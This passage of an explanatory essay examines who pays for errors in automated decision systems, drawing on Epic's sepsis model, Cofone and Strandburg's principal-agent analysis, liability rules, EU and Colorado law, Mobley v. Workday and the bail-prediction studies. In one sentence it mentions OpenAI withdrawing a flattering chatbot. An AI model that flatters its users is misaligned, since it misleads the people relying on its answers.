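The case of Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, shows a vendor's position more clearly. In 2018 Epic released a model for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Healthcare Innovation reports that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's records system when researchers first tested the sepsis model independently.

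The first version of Epic's sepsis model predicted a poor stand-in for the illness. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotics to predict sepsis, although doctors who prescribe them often already suspect an infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists both choices among the possible reasons the model did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own.

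The best-known outside test was a 2021 study of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. The result was 63%, compared with 50% for chance and the 76% to 83% claimed in Epic's fact sheet. Among 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received timely treatment, the group an alert could have helped most. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at its usual settings, detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

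When the model missed a case of sepsis, the patient might die. Missed cases also hurt the hospital, because the US government judges hospitals partly on sepsis. False alarms wasted the time of the hospital's doctors and nurses. Neither kind of error harmed Epic directly, although its reputation could suffer.

Epic had also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to a 2021 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which Becker's Hospital Review summarises in *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Hospitals qualified through an "honor roll" that also rewarded other technical upgrades. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told STAT that Epic's adoption rates meant something different if the company was in effect paying for adoption.

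Epic replied that it did not charge for the sepsis model and that the programme was voluntary. Hospitals on the honor roll had to use some sepsis-prediction tool, but they could choose another vendor's or build their own. The company also said that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at one health system and 7% at another after they introduced its model. Deaths may have fallen for other reasons, since staff at a hospital that installs an alert are probably watching more closely for sepsis anyway.

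These are good answers to the charge that Epic made money from bad predictions. But a payment for adopting a tool has the same effect as a larger saving in the benefits agency model, because it makes the deployer better off without changing the patients' losses. The programme has continued, and Becker's Hospital Review's *64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll* mentions a $748,000 grant to New York City's public hospitals. The programme has many criteria, including patients' experience and the exchange of health information, so much of such a grant may be unrelated to sepsis.

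Epic fixed much of the problem. In 2022, the year after the critical study, it released a second version that each hospital trains on its own patients' records and that uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. When the researchers set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about twice the old version's share.

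Yet more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, nearly three years later. Switching to the new version takes work. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained it on about 250,000 visits and stays before testing it. A hospital's managers see that work at once, but they have no record of which patients a better model would have saved.

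### More than an externality

Cofone and Strandburg see a *principal-agent problem* in the losses that a deployer leaves to other people, and they think that calling those losses an ordinary externality misses this important feature. In a principal-agent problem, one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more about the work and has different interests, as Holmström and Milgrom's homeowner relies on a builder. In Cofone and Strandburg's account, the public is the principal, and the deployers and vendors of decision systems are its agents.

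Wrongful decisions can be harder for outsiders to detect than pollution. People downstream of a factory can test the water, and a government can tax the pollution. But a patient whom an insurer refuses may not be able to tell whether the refusal was wrong, because the insurer holds most of the evidence. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this lets an organisation neglect its decisions, or distort them in its own favour, without the public noticing. Before a government could charge the benefits agency its full $60 per decision, it would have to discover that the software adds three wrongful denials per 100, which the agency would have good reason not to measure.

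Public agencies are easily seen as the public's agents, because they use powers that voters have delegated to them. Private firms are a harder case. Cofone and Strandburg argue that discrimination and consumer protection laws give employers, landlords and lenders some public duties, and make them the public's agents in carrying them out. A firm could reply that obeying a law does not make it anybody's agent, just as a driver who keeps to the speed limit is not working for the government. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that people disagree about how far such duties should go. They do not try to settle the disagreement, and their point about information does not depend on it.

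Cofone and Strandburg describe two ways an agent can let the public down. It can shirk when outsiders can't tell how much better its decisions could be. It can also put too much effort into avoiding the errors that people would notice and blame it for, and too little into the rest. Software has no career to protect, but people still choose its target and data, or decide which product to buy, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that the self-interest moves to those earlier choices.

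### Mistakes that deployers do pay for

Deployers sometimes do pay for their errors. A lender, for example, loses its own money when a borrower defaults, so it has good reason to predict defaults well.

A lender bears a much smaller share of the cost of refusing somebody who would have repaid than of the cost of a default. Suppose a default costs the lender $5,000, while turning away a good borrower costs the lender $300 in lost profit and the borrower $2,000. Leaving aside the harm that a default does to the borrower, the lender bears all of the loss from a default and 13% of the loss from a wrongful refusal. It makes the most money by refusing anyone with more than a 6% chance of default. If it also counted the borrower's $2,000 loss, the cut-off would be 32%.

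Cofone and Strandburg describe such a lender, which is so anxious to avoid defaults that it refuses many people who would have repaid. They add that this caution may suit some kinds of credit but not others. Society might prefer more risk in student loans, for instance, because education also benefits people other than the borrower. Lenders can also take too much risk. Before the subprime mortgage crisis, some set up their business to profit from very risky loans, for example by selling the loans to investors, who then bore the losses when borrowers defaulted.

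Officials also face consequences for some mistakes, though usually blame rather than financial loss. If a court releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, the decision may be on the news that evening, whereas nobody can ever prove that a detained defendant would have done nothing wrong. Officials who choose or design a risk tool therefore have a reason to avoid wrongful releases, even if that means many needless detentions.

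In child protection, the kind of error an agency tries harder to avoid may depend on the family. Cofone and Strandburg explain that agencies hold more data on poor families, and that fear of missing a case of abuse leads to many false alarms about them. The same agency may worry more about the consequences of falsely accusing an influential family. In other fields, an agency that expects many complaints about refusals may approve too many people. These agencies all respond to the errors that have consequences for them, which may not be the ones that do the most harm.

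Bad publicity can penalise a deployer or vendor for any kind of error, but its effect varies. OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot within days, when users everywhere could see the fault and could switch to other chatbots. Epic replaced its sepsis model the year after the critical study. Robodebt continued for almost three years after a staff member spoke to a journalist about it, and taxpayers bore most of the eventual bill of more than A$2.4 billion.

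### Error profiles as a warning sign

If deployers avoid the errors that harm them most, the pattern of the remaining errors should reveal something about their incentives. Cofone and Strandburg propose inferring those incentives from a system's error profile, which consists of its rates of wrongful denials and wrongful grants, overall and for different groups of people.

| Error profile | What Cofone and Strandburg infer |
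|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind, in every group | A conflict of interest in the design is unlikely. |
| Many errors of both kinds | The deployer should explain itself, although a rough method can be justified if a better one would cost too much. |
| A moderate, balanced number of errors | The deployer may be making too little effort, especially if the people affected have little influence. |
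| Many more errors of one kind | The deployer should explain why this imbalance is good for society. |
| More errors for one group, or a different balance of errors | A conflict of interest is likely, especially if the group is a disadvantaged one. |

An imbalance between kinds of error can be the right choice. Criminal courts are supposed to prefer letting ten guilty people go to punishing one innocent person. Refusing food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly does more harm than giving them to a family that doesn't, so a good system would make more wrongful grants than wrongful denials. If a system leaned the other way, as the benefits agency's would with a 17% cut-off, the public could reasonably ask why.

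Overall accuracy can hide differences between groups. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a system that is right for 90% of people overall, but for 97% of one group and only 65% of another. This is possible if the first group makes up about 78% of the people the system judges.

When most of a system's positive predictions are false, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a conflict of interest or a difficult task. Cofone and Strandburg cite a finding that 99.4% to 99.9% of PredPol's positive predictions were false, depending on the type of crime, and attribute this to police incentives. But even a good system for predicting rare events will raise many false alarms. At the settings Wong and colleagues used, at least 74% of the patients flagged by Epic's improved model did not have sepsis, even though false alarms take up the time of hospitals' own staff. PredPol's record is bad enough to count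 against using it at all, but it doesn't establish whether anyone could have done much better.

A more serious difficulty is that counting errors requires knowing the right answers. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's new model against three established definitions of sepsis. At the settings that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis by the definition used in training, and about one in 15 by the definition the US government uses to judge hospitals.

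Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating the errors by thoroughly reviewing a sample of cases or by checking later how decisions turned out. They say a developer can at least use its test data, though they accept that this may not measure what society cares about. For example, the hospital algorithm predicted spending, so an error profile based on spending could have missed the problem. Publishing the share of each group the algorithm selected would not have revealed it either.

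### Disclosure in stages

Cofone and Strandburg use error profiles to decide how much a deployer should have to reveal. They propose that, for important decisions, every deployer should publish its system's error profile, the method used to estimate it and how outcomes are distributed across groups. This information would not help applicants cheat or competitors copy the system. They argue that a deployer that cannot produce an error profile has failed a minimum standard, and that regulators might reasonably ban the system until it can.

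If the figures looked bad, the law would presume that the deployer should reveal more. Unless the deployer rebutted that presumption by justifying the figures, it would have to disclose further details, such as its data sources, the target it chose, its test results or parts of its code. An independent auditor, a specialist agency or a court could examine sensitive details in confidence, so the deployer would not have to make everything public.

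The error profile would also help to test a deployer's reasons for secrecy. A very accurate system is usually hard to game. If a charity looks for applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, few people without a commitment to community service will do that just to get a job. Plenty would volunteer for a single afternoon, but that would be a poor measure of commitment anyway. A deployer whose system already makes many wrongful grants can't have been very worried about undeserving people getting through, so it is suspicious if that deployer cites gaming as a reason for secrecy.

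Most real systems fall between these extremes, and some are at real risk of being gamed. Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy is sometimes best when nobody can build a better measure at a reasonable cost. They also admit that auditors and agencies are agents with their own interests, so it matters who pays them.

Publishing figures does not by itself move any of the loss back to the deployer. Insurers on HealthCare.gov have had to report their denials since the 2015 plan year. In 2024 they denied 19% of in-network claims overall, a rate similar to earlier years. Individual insurers' rates ranged from 3% to 36%. According to KFF, the federal government has not used these data to oversee insurers or to help people compare plans. This is only a partial test of Cofone and Strandburg's idea, because insurers report how many claims they deny but not how many they deny wrongly, and the most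 common reason they give is "other".

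## Can the law make deployers and vendors pay for errors?

Liability can directly increase the share of an error's cost that the deployer bears. If a court orders the benefits agency to pay $2,000 to everyone it wrongly refuses, the agency has as much reason to avoid those refusals as the applicants do. Economists and lawyers have studied how such rules affect behaviour in the case of accidents, and much of their reasoning applies to automated decisions. But existing law in the EU and the US mostly compensates people for physical injury, discrimination or misuse of their data, so someone who loses a job or a loan because of a badly chosen target often has no claim.

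### Negligence and strict liability

Under a *negligence* rule, people pay for the harm they cause only if they were careless. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand described carelessness with a formula. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

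*B* < *PL*.

A better stand-in target would cost the benefits agency $20 per decision and prevent $40 of harm. Under Hand's formula, the agency is negligent if it keeps the cheaper one.

A court might not notice a badly chosen target, however. It can fairly easily check whether the agency tested its model, because there should be a test report. To judge the target, it has to work out what the decision was for and which other targets were available, and the builders may never have discussed either. The builders can also say, often truthfully, that everyone in the industry uses the same target, as the developer of the hospital algorithm could have done. That isn't a complete defence, but the claimant has to persuade the court that the whole industry is wrong. In 1932 Judge Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of their competitors didn't carry them either.

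Under *strict liability*, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were, so the court doesn't have to judge the choice of target. The table shows what the agency gains per decision under each rule if it tested its model properly and everyone with a valid claim sues and wins full compensation. As before, the agency bears a tenth of the loss when it isn't liable.

| Rule | Cheap stand-in | Better stand-in | Agency's choice |
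|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | +$42 | +$26 | Cheap |
| Negligence, if the court looks only at testing | +$42 | +$26 | Cheap |
| Negligence, if the court also looks at the target | −$12 | +$26 | Better |
| Strict liability | −$12 | +$8 | Better |

Negligence and strict liability lead to the same choice here, but the economist Steven Shavell identified an important difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Even careful drivers have some accidents, and they have more the further they drive. Courts applying a negligence rule consider how carefully people drive, but rarely whether the trip was worth making. Under negligence, people can therefore take the right amount of care but still do too much of the activity.

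Suppose automation saves a smaller agency only $38 per decision. With the better stand-in, it saves $18 after costs but causes $20 of harm, so society would be $2 better off per decision if the agency kept its caseworkers. Under a negligence rule, the agency isn't liable because it was careful, so it keeps the $18 and automates. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm and lose $2, so it keeps its caseworkers.

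Under strict liability, a claimant must still prove that the decision was wrong. Mia could prove it with payslips, because the benefit rules set out what she was owed. Daniel could not prove that he would have brought the sales firm more business than Ruth, so he would probably lose under either rule. Strict liability therefore helps most when someone can check the decision afterwards.

The share of the harm that the agency pays for also depends on how many people claim. If only one in ten of those it wrongly refuses wins full compensation, strict liability makes it pay for a tenth of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) showed that courts could make up for this by multiplying damages, in this case by ten, to $20,000 for each successful claimant. Ordinary compensation isn't multiplied in this way, so a rule that helps people discover errors can matter as much as one that entitles them to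 damages.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting losses on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. When a system optimises the wrong target, that is almost never the person the decision is about, who didn't choose the target.

Deciding whether the vendor or the deployer should pay is harder. A vendor usually chooses the target and can correct it for all its customers at once, as Epic did when it stopped defining sepsis by billing codes. A deployer knows more about what its decisions are meant to achieve, can see what happened afterwards, and often sets the cut-off. It therefore makes sense to hold each responsible for the choices it controls.

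Vendors and deployers can also move the loss between them by contract, using an *indemnity*, in which one party promises to cover the other's liability. This does no harm if the party that pays is the one that can prevent the errors. But a large vendor may be able to make a small employer accept liability for a model the employer can't inspect.

Liability also has less effect on a firm that cannot pay in full, which Shavell (1986) called the *judgment-proof problem*. Suppose a start-up vendor has $5 million, and its product has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $500,000. It would rather take the risk than spend $1 million to remove it.

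Compulsory insurance can help, as long as the insurer charges careful vendors less. An insurer that looks only at a model's accuracy will not notice that the model optimises the wrong target, and a court might not either. Making the deployer liable too gives a firm richer than the vendor a reason to check what it buys.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product subject to a form of strict liability. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

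Claims under the directive are mainly against the manufacturer, usually the vendor, although a deployer that builds its own system can also count as the manufacturer. The claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. These rules increase the share of the costs that the vendor pays and make faults more likely to be discovered.

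But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that a person doesn't use professionally. According to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination don't create liability by themselves. A patient whose sepsis went undetected because the software predicted the wrong thing might therefore have a claim, but a person wrongly refused a loan, a job or a benefit normally would not.

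In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would mainly have made it easier to prove claims for careless use of AI under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. National law would still have decided which losses count. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

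### European rights to contest a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more useful to someone wrongly refused a loan. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may still make them if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision, which makes an appeal easier.

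A company might try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the decision with another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people's likelihood of repaying, and a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have denied making any decision, and the bank could not have explained the score.

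In February 2025, the court ruled in another credit case that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach their result. This should make errors easier to find. The GDPR also allows compensation for breaches, but it gives nobody a general right to have a system optimise a well-chosen target.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with how vendors choose targets. For systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, the vendor must document what the system is designed to optimise for and examine its assumptions about what the data measure. A vendor that used medical spending to represent medical need would have to write that assumption down. Regulators could ask to see the record, which would make a poor proxy more likely to be detected, and they could impose fines. The Act doesn't give the people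 affected a right to damages.

The Act's original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits. The Act may not cover some older systems. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme that averaged incomes as Robodebt did might not count as AI.

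### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on whether a vendor is liable for its customers' hiring decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

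Workday argued that the federal laws against employment discrimination did not cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). These laws count an employer's "agent" as an employer, and she ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a task that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants. Most software vendors would not qualify. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, for example, the spreadsheet's maker would have had no part in choosing whom to hire.

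Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer who did not know could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be, and dividing the decision between two companies would have left a gap in legal protection, as it would have in the SCHUFA case.

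The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of *disparate impact*, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In a race or sex case, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The sales firm would therefore have to defend first-year sales as a measure of a good salesperson, but only if the errors fell more heavily on a protected group. Discrimination law wouldn't help Daniel if he lost out only because he didn't take his colleagues' customers.

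Two rulings in 2026 widened Workday's possible liability. In March, Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June, she allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this law makes Workday directly liable for its own part in screening, regardless of whether its customers are liable.

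The June ruling also allowed a claim that the tools can screen out ill or disabled people through "proxy indicators", such as medical leave. Workday said that the lawsuit's claims were false, that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it makes no hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

A ruling in May made errors harder to detect. The plaintiffs had asked for the data from Workday's bias tests, but a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs also failed to get customers' records of applicants from Workday, although some customers had told them to ask Workday for them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias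 Testing* recommends that companies have legal counsel direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. Some vendors might not test at all without this protection, but it also means that the people a tool rejects may never learn what the tests found.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of them, and that each employer chooses which features to use and whom to reject. It also says that 112 of the employers the plaintiffs describe applying to had turned on a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants were rejected or heard nothing in both groups. That is a fair challenge to the claim that the software caused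 the rejections, but the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect because most applicants for any job are rejected or hear nothing.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the tools discriminate. The outcome may matter more for Workday's share of the costs than the ruling that it can be an agent, because few people could afford to prove how an algorithm treated a single application, but thousands of applicants can share the cost of experts. Claims Journal reports that there has been little litigation over AI hiring tools so far, possibly because many applicants don't know that employers use them.

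### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. According to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, the replacement drops the earlier act's duty of care and its requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, 2026), and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the same date in late November.

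The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* mostly makes automated decisions easier to notice and contest. A deployer must tell people that it uses software in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. After a refusal, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The person can then correct false data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the available evidence rather than simply default to the software's output.

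These rights help less when the system optimises the wrong target. People can correct inaccurate facts, but not "opinions, predictions, scores", and Daniel's facts were accurate. A reviewer might still see his merits, but the deployer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A firm that rejects 1,800 applicants a year could argue that reviewing them all would not be commercially reasonable. Vendors must give deployers a list of known limitations and the categories of training data, but the law doesn't explicitly require them to name the target.

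The law requires courts to divide fault for discrimination between vendor and deployer according to each one's part in the violation, and it voids any indemnity that protects either from liability for its own discrimination. A vendor that designs a discriminatory model therefore can't use its contracts to make employers pay for it. The law leaves existing rights to sue intact but creates no new ones.

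Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and usually has to give an offender 60 days to fix the violation first. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for 2026–27, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. The privacy campaign group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individuals cannot sue over breaches and that many of the most likely users are exempt. For example, hospitals and health insurers covered by federal privacy law are excused from most of the notice and review duties except when they are hiring. A Colorado hospital using the algorithm that predicted spending would only need to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

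California's new rules start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, and that they require businesses, with some exceptions, to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal.

### Objections to liability

Liability could make deployers approve too many people if damages exceed the loss. If the benefits agency had to pay the full $2,000 for each wrongful denial, it would refuse applicants whose chance of being ineligible was above 67%, which is the best cut-off overall. If courts awarded $5,000, the cut-off would rise to 83%. Out of 100 applicants who each had an 80% chance of being ineligible, the agency would then approve all 100, losing $80,000 in wrongful grants to prevent $40,000 of harm. This is a good reason to match damages to the loss. But the agency started with a cut-off of 17%, so approving more people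 would be an improvement until the cut-off passed 67%.

Deployers might also abandon useful tools, because they would pay for all of the harm but receive only some of the benefits. Suppose the cheap stand-in also gives each applicant an answer several weeks sooner, a benefit worth $20 per applicant. Automation is then worth $8 per decision overall ($48 plus $20, minus $60), but under strict liability the agency would lose $12 per decision and give it up. A negligence rule may be better when a tool greatly benefits people other than the deployer, if courts examine the tool's target. Applying the same rule to people and software, as Lin did, also helps, because a deployer then can't escape liability by switching between them.

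Businesses worry about compliance costs as well as damages. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost. The Chamber wants at least 12 months to prepare after the rules become final. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding. That focus would also do little for rejected applicants, since choosing a poor target is rarely intentional wrongdoing.

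Vendors will probably pass some of these costs on to their customers. That is partly how liability is supposed to work, because a product that causes more harm becomes more expensive and a safer competitor can undercut it. In hiring, the customer is the employer, so rejected applicants don't pay the higher price directly, though borrowers and policyholders might in lending and insurance.

When a public agency pays damages, the money comes from taxpayers, who can't switch to another government. The officials who chose the target seldom pay anything themselves. Damages can also come late. A judge approved the second Robodebt settlement more than six years after the government stopped raising debts from income averages alone. An early court order against such a practice could protect people while the scheme is still running, even if it awards no damages.

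## Is an imperfect proxy still better than human judgement?

A deployer that gives up a flawed system usually has to go back to the judgement of officials, doctors or managers, who also make mistakes and whose targets nobody wrote down either. Some of the strongest arguments for algorithms come from researchers who know the proxy problem well, including Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who helped expose the bias in the hospital algorithm.

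### Umbrellas and rain dances

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two decisions about rain. A ruler deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. A commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, because the umbrella won't change the weather. They argue that economists concentrate on causal questions, although many public decisions depend more on predictions, which machine learning is good at making.

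Suppose the payoff *π* depends on a decision *X* and an outcome *Y*. The effect of changing the decision is

d*π*/d*X* = ∂*π*/∂*X* + (∂*π*/∂*Y*)(∂*Y*/∂*X*).

The term ∂*π*/∂*X* is the value of the decision for a given outcome. An umbrella is more useful in heavy rain, so estimating its value requires a forecast. The rest of the formula covers any effect the decision has on the outcome, and estimating that requires evidence about causes. This part is zero for an umbrella because carrying one doesn't affect the rain.

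Their main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it does little for someone who dies within a year. The researchers trained a model on 65,395 patients to predict who would die between one and twelve months afterwards. They left out the first month because the surgery itself may cause those deaths, which would make it a rain-dance problem. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. Giving those patients' operations to other eligible people would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

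### The New York bail study

Bail is the best-known example. After an arrest in the US, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. In a 2018 study, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two colleagues compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's, using the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the study's main measure of "crime" was missed court dates.

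The study had to deal with selective labels, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers relied on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The records show how all 90 behaved, so the researchers can compare the failures among the remaining 80 with those among the strict judge's 80. To project the effects of a completely new policy, they also had to use the records of similar people who went free to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved.

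The algorithm was projected to cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or to jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. A city could choose either, or some of each, but not both in full. The gain comes from correcting judges' mistakes in ranking defendants by risk. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) reports that judges jailed about 10% of the defendants who posed almost no risk, and released nearly half of some groups whose risk of failure was as high as four in five.

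The bail researchers warn that judges may care about things the algorithm does not predict, such as violence or racial inequality. A judge who jails a man because he is likely to attack his wife has not made a mistake, even if the man would have turned up in court. The researchers therefore checked other outcomes and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This addresses the concern well for goals that appear in the records, but not for goals that nobody recorded, such as keeping a parent at home with a small child.

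### A policy that pays for itself

Ludwig and colleagues then estimated what such algorithms are worth to the public. They used the marginal value of public funds, which divides a policy's benefit to people by its net cost to the government. Economists call this value infinite when a policy benefits people and saves the government more than it costs.

For New York they assumed 20,000 hearings a year, half of them ending in detention. The bail study implied that an algorithm could free about 40% of those 10,000 people, but they assumed that judges using it would achieve only a quarter of that, or 1,000 fewer jail stays. An average stay on Rikers Island, the city's main jail, lasts 115 days and costs about $1,500 a day. Avoiding one stay saves only about a fifth of its cost, or $34,500, so 1,000 fewer stays would save $34.5 million a year. The algorithm cost perhaps $4 million to build and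 introduce.

On these figures, 116 fewer stays a year would cover the cost, so the result depends less on how closely judges follow the advice than on whether the city saves a fifth of the average cost. Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that staffing at Rikers hardly changed as the number of prisoners fell sharply. If the city saved only 2%, the tool would not pay for itself in its first year, although New York had been using it since 2019. Ludwig also runs the research centre that helped the city build it.

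They found infinite values in three other cases: choosing which workplaces to inspect for safety, which emergency patients to test for a heart attack, and which college students to put in remedial classes. The college figures come from a randomised experiment, while the others are projections from past records.

The authors say that they picked their examples, so they can't claim that algorithms beat other policies on average, and they call for more research and testing before governments expand these programmes. They also limit the exercise to algorithms that are carefully built and "properly aligned with the objectives of policymakers", which excludes every system with a badly chosen target. Their estimates are evidence of what a good algorithm could be worth, but not of how often an agency that buys an algorithm will get a good one.

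### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues think agencies rarely do. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples of predictive optimisation, and studied eight that affect many people or have serious consequences. These include COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend, and Optum's Impact Pro, the hospital algorithm. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections.

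| Objection | An example from the paper |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. | Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because of failing grades and one because of a move to another city. Tutoring helps only one of them. |
| The target differs from what people care about. | COMPAS predicts arrests, not crimes. |
| The training data come from different people. | Courts across the US use a tool developed on a small sample of defendants in Ohio. |
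| Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately. | COMPAS has 137 inputs, but a formula with two did about as well. |
| Errors fall unevenly on different groups. | COMPAS wrongly flags Black defendants as risky more often than white ones. |
| Letting people contest decisions uses up the savings. | Defendants can't correct errors in the data that COMPAS uses about them. |
| People adapt to the measure. | COMPAS asks defendants whether "a hungry person has a right to steal". |

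Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in every case, and conclude that these faults are inherent in the method. However, in 34 of the 56 combinations of objection and case, the evidence was partial or came from a similar system. They attribute this mainly to companies' secrecy and a shortage of published research. That is plausible, but the pattern is still less firmly established than the full table suggests.

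The objection about accuracy is also weaker than it was. It relies partly on a finding that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people in the study's three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when people weren't told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such feedback.

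### Arrests are not crimes

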